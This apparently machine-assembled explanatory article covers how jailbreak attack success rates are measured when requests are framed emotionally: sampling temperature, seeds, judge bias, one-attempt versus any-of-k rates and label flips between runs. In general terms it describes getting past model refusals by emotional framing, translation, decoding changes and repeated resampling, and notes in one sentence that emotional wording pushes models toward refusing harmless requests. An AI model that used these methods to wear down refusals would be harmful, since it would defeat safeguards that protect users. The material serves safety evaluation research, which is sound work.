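# Run-to-run variance and wording sensitivity in attack success rates under emotional pressure

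## How compliance under emotional pressure becomes a percentage

Companies train large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Users sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request, which is commonly called a jailbreak. Researchers usually measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. They use this rate to compare attacks, rank models and argue that a new training method makes a model safer.

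Some rewordings leave the request unchanged but present the user as terrified, grieving or begging. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) put 512 harmful requests into eleven styles, including fearful, pleading and mournful, and sent them to sixteen models. The percentages from such a test are more like opinion poll results than fixed properties of a model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, states that every element of its procedure adds variance, or spread between results that ought to agree. To compare two such percentages, a reader therefore needs to know how much each would change if the test were run again.

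### The request and its framing

A harmless request can stand in for harmful ones when testing compliance. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tried classic persuasion techniques on a chatbot with the request "Call me a jerk." Ethan Mollick, a coauthor, told Knowledge at Wharton that the model complied 28% of the time, and about half the time if the user first said how impressive it was compared with other models.

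The tester first chooses a request. "Call me a jerk" is one insult among many, and a model that refuses it might accept a milder one. Larger test sets involve the same choice. Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 prompts, kept those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve models, and ranked these by how many models had answered safely. Two people then picked 24 from the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories. This gave 264 requests that models usually refuse but sometimes don't. Such requests are useful for seeing an attack work, but they aren't a random sample of harmful requests, as the researchers acknowledge. Without any attack, the eight models under test gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of the requests about violent crime (3 of 192 answers) and 20.31% of those about sexual content (39 of 192). A test set with more requests from one of these categories and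 fewer from the other would have given a different average for the same models.

Testers sometimes pick requests because a model might either comply or refuse. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a larger follow-up to the jerk study, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models how to synthesize six regulated substances. They chose substances within a range where the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. This makes sense, since a request that models always refuse can't show much about what persuasion adds. But the 35.3% compliance rate they found without persuasion depends partly on where they set that range.

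The tester then adds emotion, perhaps by writing: "I've had a dreadful week. Please call me a jerk." The tester could instead describe a frightening week, put the plea after the request, or extend it to a paragraph. Panda and Rai made their framings in two ways. They wrote templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for the harmful request, and they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in the wanted style. A template keeps the request word for word, but any quirk in its one sentence affects every result. With rewrites, the quirks vary from one request to the next, but the rewriting model may soften or sharpen what the user is asking for.

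Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, left the harmful requests unchanged and added a fixed suffix that presses the model to comply. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) studied a related problem, in which users push a model to change its answer to a question. It kept the push identical and placed an emotional or fallacious opening before it, using three wordings of most openings so that no single phrasing could determine the result. In their 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context, because a longer prompt may change the answer regardless of its content.

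Emotional wording does not necessarily raise the rate. *EmoRSS* (2026) compared matched plain and emotional requests on two models of about eight billion parameters each. The emotional wording moved harmless requests towards refusal but did not shift harmful ones consistently in either direction.

### The draw

The model builds its answer one token at a time rather than retrieving a single stored answer for each prompt. A token is a word or piece of a word. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process is called sampling, and each finished answer is one sample.

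Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters each pick. As Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities. For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, at temperature *T*, the probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that only two openings are in play after "Please call me a jerk": "Sorry", with a score of 2, and "Okay", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "Okay" has a probability of 27%. At 0.5 it falls to 12%, at 2 it rises to 38%, and as the temperature approaches 0 the higher score always wins, so the answer always opens with "Sorry".

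The first few tokens matter because every later one depends on them. An answer that opens with "Okay" will probably go on to give an insult. Microsoft's documentation shows the same effect with stories generated by running one prompt several times. The stories share some phrases but diverge more as they get longer.

Mollick's 28% is a probability, but a tester who asks once sees only a yes or a no. Two testers who each ask the same model once, in the same words, will get different labels about 40% of the time (2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.40).

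A seed gives some control over this. It is the starting number from which a computer's random number generator computes a long, irregular-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence and so, in principle, the same answer, but OpenAI (2023) offered only "mostly deterministic" outputs to developers who set one, because the company's servers and their configuration can change. A seed also doesn't make the repeated answer typical, since that answer is still one arbitrary draw among many.

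Panda and Rai set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all of the random variation from the measurement, although Real Python warns that even 0 doesn't guarantee identical results. However, the resulting rate describes a setting that many users never encounter. Some current models no longer offer the option. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, so anyone who tests those models can't reduce the variation this way.

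### The verdict and the average

A person or a program then has to label the answer. If the model writes "You're a jerk", the answer is easy to label. If it writes "You're a lovable goof, and I hope next week is better", one judge will call it compliance and another will call it a polite refusal. Meincke and colleagues found so many half-answers in 2026 that they labeled compliance as none, partial or full.

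The judge can be a person, a rule or another language model. The simplest rules search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without them as a success. Emotional framing can lead these rules to misclassify answers, because a model may well begin with "I'm sorry you've had such a week" and then deliver the insult. A rule that searches for "sorry" would count that answer as a refusal. Model judges consider more of the answer but also make mistakes. When Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful.

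After that it is arithmetic. With one answer for each of 100 requests and ten labels of "complied", the attack success rate is 10%. (Some testers try each request several times and count it if any attempt succeeds. That gives a higher number and answers a different question.)

A claim about a training method adds a step at the start, which is the training itself. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes to flatter their users, with and without an intervention meant to limit how much of the flattery they learned, and compared how well the models refused under pressure. In the largest model, refusal under pressure was 41.1% higher, in relative terms, for a selected version trained with the intervention than for ordinary training. But training also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples, so a second run with a different seed gives a slightly different model with its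 own compliance rate. A claim that the method works covers all the models it would produce, including those nobody has trained.

### Random error and bias

Repetition averages out only some of these accidents. Random error pushes a result up in one repetition and down in another, so the average over many repetitions approaches the right value. The clearest example is the random sampling of the model's answer. If we request the insult a thousand times, the share of insults will be close to 28%. Bias is error in the same direction each time, so more repetition only brings the average closer to the wrong number.

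The choice of judge can heavily bias the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and labelled the results in several ways. A rule that looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a model judge with written criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The gap arose partly because the models often only translated the request back into English, as one of the three models did in 31 of the 50 answers reviewed. The rule counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no harmful help. More runs would make the 96% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the share of requests that got harmful help.

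Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for a judge's bias. If *α* is the true rate of compliance, the rate that a test will show on average is

(share of compliant answers the judge catches) × *α* + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *α*).

With the error rates from the MLCommons check, a model that truly complies with 10% of requests would score 0.836 × 0.10 + 0.379 × 0.90, or about 42%. A model that complies with 5% would score about 40%. The more compliant model still scores higher, but a twofold difference in compliance shows up as a gap of only about two percentage points.

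That calculation probably overstates the damage in the MLCommons benchmark itself. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers can't flag a smaller share of any large set, yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have erred less often on the benchmark's answers than on the 859 human-labelled ones in the check. A judge's error rate therefore depends on which answers it grades, which complicates comparisons between models because they write differently. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply half the time, and the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each model, so their measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%.

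Whether an error averages out also depends on what the tester repeats. Sampling more answers to the same prompts averages out only the random variation between answers. If all 100 requests go into the same fearful template, that template's peculiarities affect every answer and act like a bias in any estimate of the effect of fear in general, however many answers the tester collects. Meincke and colleagues ran 126,000 conversations in 2026, 500 for each combination of model, substance, persuasion technique and prompt type. They still warn against reading their results as a ranking of the techniques, because the effects varied substantially with how they had worded each one.

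### Ten out of a hundred against five

In a hypothetical test, two models each receive 100 harmful requests in an emotional framing and answer each request once. Model A complies with 10 requests and model B with 5.

The figures of 10 and 5 accurately describe the 200 answers. A company choosing between the models would want to conclude more from them, namely that B is more robust under emotional pressure, perhaps twice as robust. That conclusion also covers requests that weren't in the test, pleas worded differently, and the answers both models would give tomorrow. Chouldechova and colleagues make this distinction using observed rates of 0.65 and 0.40 for two attacks. These rates are estimates of underlying quantities, called estimands, which are what people want to compare.

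A and B differ by five labels. They would have tied if five of A's answers had opened with "Sorry" instead of "Okay", or if three partial answers had been graded more strictly and two others had been sampled differently. To calculate how often two equally robust models would differ this much by chance, one needs more than the two percentages. One also needs to know whether both models got the same requests, how many wordings the tester used, and how many times each model answered.

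## Success on one attempt, on any of several, or on all of them

Models A and B answered each of their 100 requests once. Suppose the tester sends B each of its requests another eleven times, always in a new conversation, and counts a request as a success if any of the eleven answers complies. B's score could rise from 5% to 43% with no change to the model. Researchers call both numbers the "attack success rate".

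### Three rates for one request

Take a single request in one fixed wording, and let *p* be the probability that the model complies on one try. If *p* stays the same and no try influences another, then:

- the one-attempt rate, the probability that a single try succeeds, is *p*;
- the any-of-*k* rate, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ;
- the all-of-*k* rate, the probability that every one of *k* tries succeeds, is *p*ᵏ.

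One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The any-of-*k* rate, the probability that at least one try succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 5% and *k* = 11, all eleven tries fail with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, so the any-of-11 rate is about 43%. The all-of-11 rate is 0.05¹¹, which is practically zero.

Trying a request in different framings can take the place of repeating it. A tester who uses Panda and Rai's eleven styles and counts a request as successful when any style works gives the model eleven chances to comply. Since *p* may differ between styles, the probability of eleven refusals is the product of each style's refusal probability.

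The formulas also assume that the tries are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, gives a similar condition for repeated trials, that earlier attempts must leave behind nothing that could affect later ones. A user who opens a new chat for every try roughly meets this condition, but one who keeps pleading in the same chat does not, because the earlier pleas and refusals become part of the model's input for the next answer. That could raise or lower *p*, so testers interested in this kind of persistence have to run the long conversations.

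In practice nobody knows *p*, and testers estimate the rates from a limited number of answers. Say a model answered one request 20 times and complied once. Putting 1/20 into the formula gives 43% for any-of-11, but this shortcut comes out too low on average. The usual estimator looks at every possible group of 11 among the 20 answers and takes the share of groups that contain a success. For *n* answers with *c* successes, that share is

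1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Here it gives 55%, because the one compliant answer belongs to 11 out of every 20 groups. Over repeated evaluations this estimator averages exactly 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026). The matching estimator for all-of-*k* is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), which is zero here, since one success can't fill a group of eleven.

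### Why the spread of *p* matters

A test contains many requests, and each has its own *p*. The one-attempt rate for the whole test depends only on the average *p*, but the any-of-*k* and all-of-*k* rates also depend on how *p* varies between requests. The following calculation uses 100 hypothetical requests with an average *p* of 5% throughout.

| How *p* is spread | One attempt | Any of 11 | All of 11 |
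|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 43% | about 0% |
| 10% for 50 requests, 0 for the other 50 | 5% | 34% | about 0% |
| 100% for 5 requests, 0 for the other 95 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Repeating the requests produces new successes if each has a 5% chance, but not if the model always complies with five requests and never with the rest. For a given average, the any-of-*k* rate is highest when all requests have the same *p*, so putting an average *p* into the formula gives an upper limit.

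Counting success on any of several attempts can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose A always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the others, while B has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. A looks worse on one attempt, with a success rate of 10% against B's 5%. Over eleven attempts, A's rate stays at 10% while B's rises to 43%.

Such reversals also happen in real tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 17.60% on all 20 tries. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share on all 20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on one attempt and second on all 20. The tasks were useful work, so a high all-of-20 rate was desirable, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful compliance.

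Published safety results also show the effect of an uneven *p*. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document about the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic gives success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads during a task. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.4% on one attempt and 4.8% within fifteen. For Claude Fable 5, the rates were 0.6% and 6.5%. If *p* had been the same in every scenario, the fifteen-attempt rates would have been higher, at about 5.8% and 8.6%. For Fable 5.1, the rate within fifteen attempts was 1.0%. Most of its failures came from tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding.

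The gap between the simple formula and the real average grows with *k*. For a single request, the probability that all tries have failed shrinks by the same factor with each new try. Earlier researchers found that the average over many requests approaches 100% much more slowly, along a power law, in which doubling the number of tries cuts the shortfall by a constant factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to requests whose *p* is tiny but not zero, because some of them still need many more tries however large *k* gets. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p* raised to the power *b* − 1.

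They checked this against jailbreak data for 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models had the predicted cluster of requests with per-attempt success rates near zero. Llama 3 8B did not, since every request had succeeded within the permitted number of tries, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of *p* with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. After a large number of tries *k*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is then roughly

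Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*) × *k*^(−*α*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 9.5, the average *p* is again 5%, yet about 30% of requests would still be unbroken after 100 tries. If every request had a *p* of exactly 5%, only 0.6% would be. Halving the 30% would take four times as many tries.

A tester therefore can't use the average one-attempt rate to calculate the risk over a thousand attempts. Success counts for each request help, but a request with no success in 50 attempts may have a *p* of zero or of half a percent. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve to the full distribution of counts, including the zeros. On artificial data where the exponent was known, their estimates of it had about a tenth of the standard method's error.

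### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a claim about safety. They begin with what a tester has to specify before there is anything to estimate:

- a criterion for which answers count as undesirable;
- a distribution of requests, meaning which harmful requests matter and in what proportions;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the method, the attacker's resources and the model's settings.

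They call this a probabilistic threat model. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at a request into one verdict. The threat model and the rule together define the estimand, so changing the rule from one attempt to any-of-*k* changes the estimand, even if the model, the requests and the judge stay the same.

Their sufficient condition for a meaningful comparison has two parts. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be worth comparing even if we knew both exactly. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Adding patients would make both percentages more precise but would not improve the comparison. A test of emotional pressure has the same flaw if it makes the plain request once but counts the pleading version as a success when any of eleven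 pleas works.

The other part is measurement validity, which requires the observed rates to accurately measure the quantities they are meant to estimate. A biased judge or badly chosen requests can violate it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Answering one would clearly have broken the relevant OpenAI policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, but helping with a permitted request isn't a safety failure.

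Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues as an example of an incoherent comparison. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. The new attack kept the requests unchanged and varied the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token. For every request, Huang and colleagues generated eight answers in each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. The established attack searched for text to add to each request for 500 steps, but then generated only one answer.

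So 0.89 was close to a rate of success on at least one of 392 attempts, while 0.31 was a one-attempt rate. A request with a *p* of only 1% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The reanalysis shows that we can't tell from these two numbers which attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the older attack 392 tries, using versions of the added text from different steps of its search.

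### What resampling alone can do

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They drew 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests in every one of the 49 settings from the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), which gave 2,401 answers per request for each model. This let them compare one try with 49 tries within the same setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original settings stopped at 1.0.

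On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 in almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature and with the number of candidate tokens the software could choose from. The two rates differed because, at higher temperatures, *p* fell for many requests that had often succeeded and rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, but even a small rise from zero can add a lot to an any-of-49 rate.

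A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. At a low temperature, a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Both the one-attempt rate and the any-of-49 rate are 20%. At a higher temperature, it complies with the 20 requests 60% of the time and with the 80 requests 10% of the time. The one-attempt rate is still 20%, because 20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.1 = 20. But a request with a *p* of 10% succeeds at least once in 49 tries more than 99% of the time, so the any-of-49 rate is now close to 100%. (Requests with a *p* between 0 and 1 are also the ones whose labels can flip between runs.)

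The finding partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who argued that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. For the 13B model, the settings mostly increased vulnerability when combined with many tries. This is less true of the 7B model, whose one-attempt success rate rose more clearly with temperature.

If repetition raises success rates this much, a new attack should have to outperform it. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 tries worked. For their baseline, they tried each request without a jailbreak only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried it 50 times, using the 160 requests published with the original study and running Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. Repeating the requests without a jailbreak reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 0.88 on that model,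 and most of the others scored below 0.6.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 0.83 also doesn't estimate what someone would get from Llama 2 in everyday use, because a temperature of 2.0 is very high and some of the 160 requests were mild, as the political examples show. Chu and colleagues had already found a one-attempt baseline of 0.31 on this model.

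Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on a user's own computer. In their main test, which used one answer per request, the model judge had counted no successes. When they sampled 100 answers per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual review put the share at about 42%. The refusal-phrase rule gave 100%, partly because it counted some incoherent answers as successes. These requests were evidently harder than those of Chu and colleagues.

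That result is consistent with different values of *p*. An any-of-100 rate of 50% would arise if every request had a *p* of about 0.7%, or if half had a *p* of 5% and the rest never succeeded. The one-attempt rate would be about 0.7% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

### Which rate suits which user

Most people in distress who ask a chatbot for something dangerous are not running an attack, and they may ask only once and act on the answer. The one-attempt rate describes their situation best, provided the test uses the settings they would encounter and the kinds of message they would send. Anthropic has roughly this kind of test, in which Claude receives a single message about suicide or self-harm with no earlier conversation. These tests omit the system prompt used in Anthropic's own products, so they measure the model's underlying tendencies more than what users of those products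 experience. A low one-attempt rate can still mean many harmful answers. If 100,000 people each ask once and *p* is 5%, about 5,000 of them will get what they asked for.

For a user who keeps trying, the any-of-*k* rate is the natural measure. It needs a realistic *k*, perhaps three for someone who presses "regenerate" in frustration and several hundred for someone with a script. Since no single *k* covers both, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success grows with the number of tries.

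A company might want to make the stronger promise that its model refuses a request however often a user asks. The probability of *k* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, or one minus the any-of-*k* rate. No finite test can establish the promise for unlimited tries. For example, a request with a *p* of 1% will go 100 tries without a success 37% of the time. The all-of-*k* attack success rate instead identifies the requests that the model has stopped refusing altogether. If a tearful preamble made a model comply with a request on all of 20 tries, developers would have a more predictable failure to fix than if it complied once in 20.

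The argument for using any-of-*k* to measure risk is that one success can be enough to cause harm. A determined user can discard 99 refusals and use the hundredth answer. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) makes a similar argument about different versions of an attack. Against Mistral-7B, the best of three templates succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Testing only the best template would have missed 19 vulnerable requests. The templates' successes overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, since independent successes at their separate rates of 53%, 55% and 69% would have covered about 93% of requests.

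There are also two reasons to discount a high any-of-*k* rate. First, it assumes that the user can recognise the one good answer, which is easy for an insult but much harder for technical instructions that may be wrong. Selection by a machine seems to work fairly well. When Chouldechova and colleagues let a scoring model choose the answer, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge could pick from all of them. But the scorer and the judge had the same kind of training, so they may have made the same mistakes. Second, a judge that sometimes mistakes a safe answer for a harmful one has *k* chances to do so on every request.

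Any-of-*k* can still measure persistent misuse, but it misleads when the two sides of a comparison have different values of *k*. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that placed the request in a fictional story and one that repeatedly rewrote it. The story attack got one answer per request and scored 32%, while the rewriting attack got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When they gave the story attack five answers and the rewriting attack one search of up to five rounds, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of answers can't account for the whole reversal, and equal numbers of answers can still require different amounts of computation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unaltered request with the same settings and number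 of tries as the attack, alongside a one-attempt baseline. A tester who sends an emotionally pleading version of a request eleven times should therefore send the plain version eleven times too.

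## Sampling temperature and random seeds

Extra tries help an attacker only if the model's answers vary between tries. How much they vary depends on the prompt and the temperature. Panda and Rai set the temperature to 0 in their test of emotional styles, but many people use chatbots at higher temperatures, where the same request can have a different chance of success.

### From scores to a first word

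In the earlier "Please call me a jerk" example, suppose the only possible openings are "Sorry" (score 2) and "Okay" (score 1). At a temperature of *T*, the odds in favour of "Sorry" are exp(1/*T*) to 1, so "Okay" has a 27% probability at a temperature of 1.0 but only 3.4% at 0.3.

If we swap the scores so that "Okay" has the 2, its probability is 73% at temperature 1.0 and 97% at 0.3. A lower temperature therefore favours whichever opening already has the higher score, whether or not it is a refusal. In a test with one request where the refusal scores higher and one where "Okay" does, the average chance of "Okay" is 50% at both temperatures, but two runs of the same request disagree 39% of the time at 1.0 and only 7% of the time at 0.3.

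The seed affects the output when the software draws a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes this draw as a lookup. The software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains it. With the original scores and a temperature of 1.0, "Sorry" covers the line from 0 to 0.73, so the number 0.8 gives "Okay". At 0.3, "Sorry" reaches to 0.97, and the same 0.8 gives "Sorry". The same seed can therefore lead to an insult at one temperature, or with one wording, and a refusal at another. Running five seeds just draws five answers that someone else can try to reproduce.

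Since every later token depends on the first ones, an opening like "Sorry" makes a refusal much more likely. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied this in seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. It started from greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Most software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding because the sampling formula divides by the temperature. Under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

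The prompt usually determines the most likely outcome before the model generates its first word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model would refuse under greedy decoding and one that it wouldn't, the classifier gave the first a higher refusal score more than 99% of the time. Random sampling then determines whether the model's answer matches the most likely one. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of Qwen 2.5's answers to prompts it refuses under greedy decoding diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those began with a different refusal, and the rest no longer began like a known refusal.

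Across all seven models, 91.9% of answers sampled at temperature 2.0 kept the refusal given under greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, about 57% would have lost it at least once in ten answers. The observed range is lower, so the losses are probably concentrated in a minority of prompts, though the comparison is inexact because the 8.1% also includes incoherent text. Most tests also use temperatures far below 2.0.

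Howard and colleagues built a safeguard that first generates the opening of an answer with greedy decoding. If the opening continues as a refusal, the user gets that refusal; otherwise the software discards it and samples an ordinary answer. This raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The check can miss answers that start as if complying and refuse later, but these made up only 4.3% of the refusals it missed.

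### How often labels flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often repeated sampling changes how a model's answer to the same request is classified. Larsen sent 876 direct harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds at each, for 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

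Over the 20 answers, the label changed at least once for 18.3% of requests on Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and 27.8% on Qwen 3 8B. These figures combine the effects of seed and temperature. The next table separates them by giving the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
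|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flip rates rose with temperature on every model, although on Qwen 3 nearly all of the increase came between 0 and 0.3.

A flip rate also depends on the number of runs. A request with a 5% chance of compliance has about a 23% chance of flipping within five runs and a 64% chance within twenty. Larsen's 18–28% over twenty runs therefore can't be compared directly with a flip rate measured over three.

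The flips were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that definition, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. That is 100 unstable copyright requests, while Larsen's total for Llama 3.1 8B was about 125, so copyright probably accounts for most of the instability. A test set with few copyright requests would likely show fewer flips. It makes sense that models answer inconsistently when asked to reproduce a song lyric, since many people wouldn't consider that dangerous.

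Larsen's study provides limited evidence about emotional pressure because it used direct requests, with no frightened or grieving user, and its 15 requests about self-harm are too few to show that this category is stable. Emotional framing could plausibly make flips between refusal and compliance more common if it moves requests that a model firmly refuses closer to the point where it might go either way. But it could also push requests past that point, so that the model complies every time.

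Some flips occur without a model switching between refusing and helping. For example, an answer that gives a little information with many warnings may be labeled a refusal in one run and partial compliance in the next. Attack success rates are calculated from yes-or-no outcomes, so Larsen recalculated the flip rates with two labels instead of three. The average across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. The 11.4% figure, less than half the three-label rate, is the relevant one for a test that counts only full compliance as a success.

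### Many flips, little change in the average

Labels can flip often between runs while the attack success rate stays nearly the same. Suppose a model always refuses 700 of 876 requests and complies half the time with each of the other 176. Two runs will disagree on about 88 requests, or 10% of the test, but about half of those changes go from refusal to compliance and half go the other way. Both runs will give a success rate of around 10%, and they will typically differ by only about one percentage point.

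The effects of temperature changes can cancel out in the same way, as in the nearly flat one-attempt rate that Chouldechova and colleagues found on Llama 2 13B, but they don't always. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied least often at a temperature of 1.0, in 3.0% of answers, compared with 5.9% over all four temperatures. Yet its labels also flipped most at that temperature. Larsen suspects that the higher temperature produced some incoherent answers that didn't address the request, which would lower the compliance rate without making the model more cautious.

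A company that wants to know how many harmful answers a model will give to a large group of users needs the average success rate. Flips between success and failure across runs matter for claims about individual requests. If a researcher publishes 50 requests that got harmful answers from a model, some of them may fail on the next run. A developer who reruns them after an update may then credit the update for refusals that the old model would also have given.

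Flips also matter when users repeat a request. Larsen found 454 combinations of request and model with at least one fully compliant answer among the twenty, and estimated the average number of tries each would need for a first success. The median of these estimates was two. This excludes the roughly 3,000 combinations with no fully compliant answer, some of which would presumably produce one after more tries.

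### How far to trust a single run

Larsen also checked how often a single answer to a request gets the same label as most of the five answers at that temperature. This analysis covered only Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0.

These percentages overstate how reliable a single run is, because that run is also one of the five that determine the majority result it is compared with. With a fair coin, which has no usual side, one toss out of five matches the majority of the five about 69% of the time, but it would match the majority of five new tosses only 50% of the time. The majority of three of the five tosses matches about 81% of the time, and the majority of all five matches 100% of the time by construction. Larsen's requests are mostly much more predictable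 than a coin, so the distortion in the overall figures is smaller, but it is largest for the unstable requests, for which repeated runs matter most.

The same problem affects the advice on sample size. An earlier version of Larsen's paper recommended at least three answers per request and reported over 97% agreement with the majority. In the current revision, which compares against all twenty answers across the four temperatures, three answers reach 95.1% and ten reach 97.8%. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, three seeds reach 94.8%, and only the full five exceed 97%, which is automatic because they are compared with themselves. Larsen now advises using more samples at higher temperatures. The direction of that advice is sound, but the comparison can't show that five samples are enough.

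Majority labels are also unsuitable for estimating an attack success rate. If a model complies with every request 30% of the time, the majority label for nearly every request will be "refused" once there are enough runs, and the measured success rate will approach zero, even though a user who asks once has a 30% chance of success. Averaging the individual labels recovers the 30%.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

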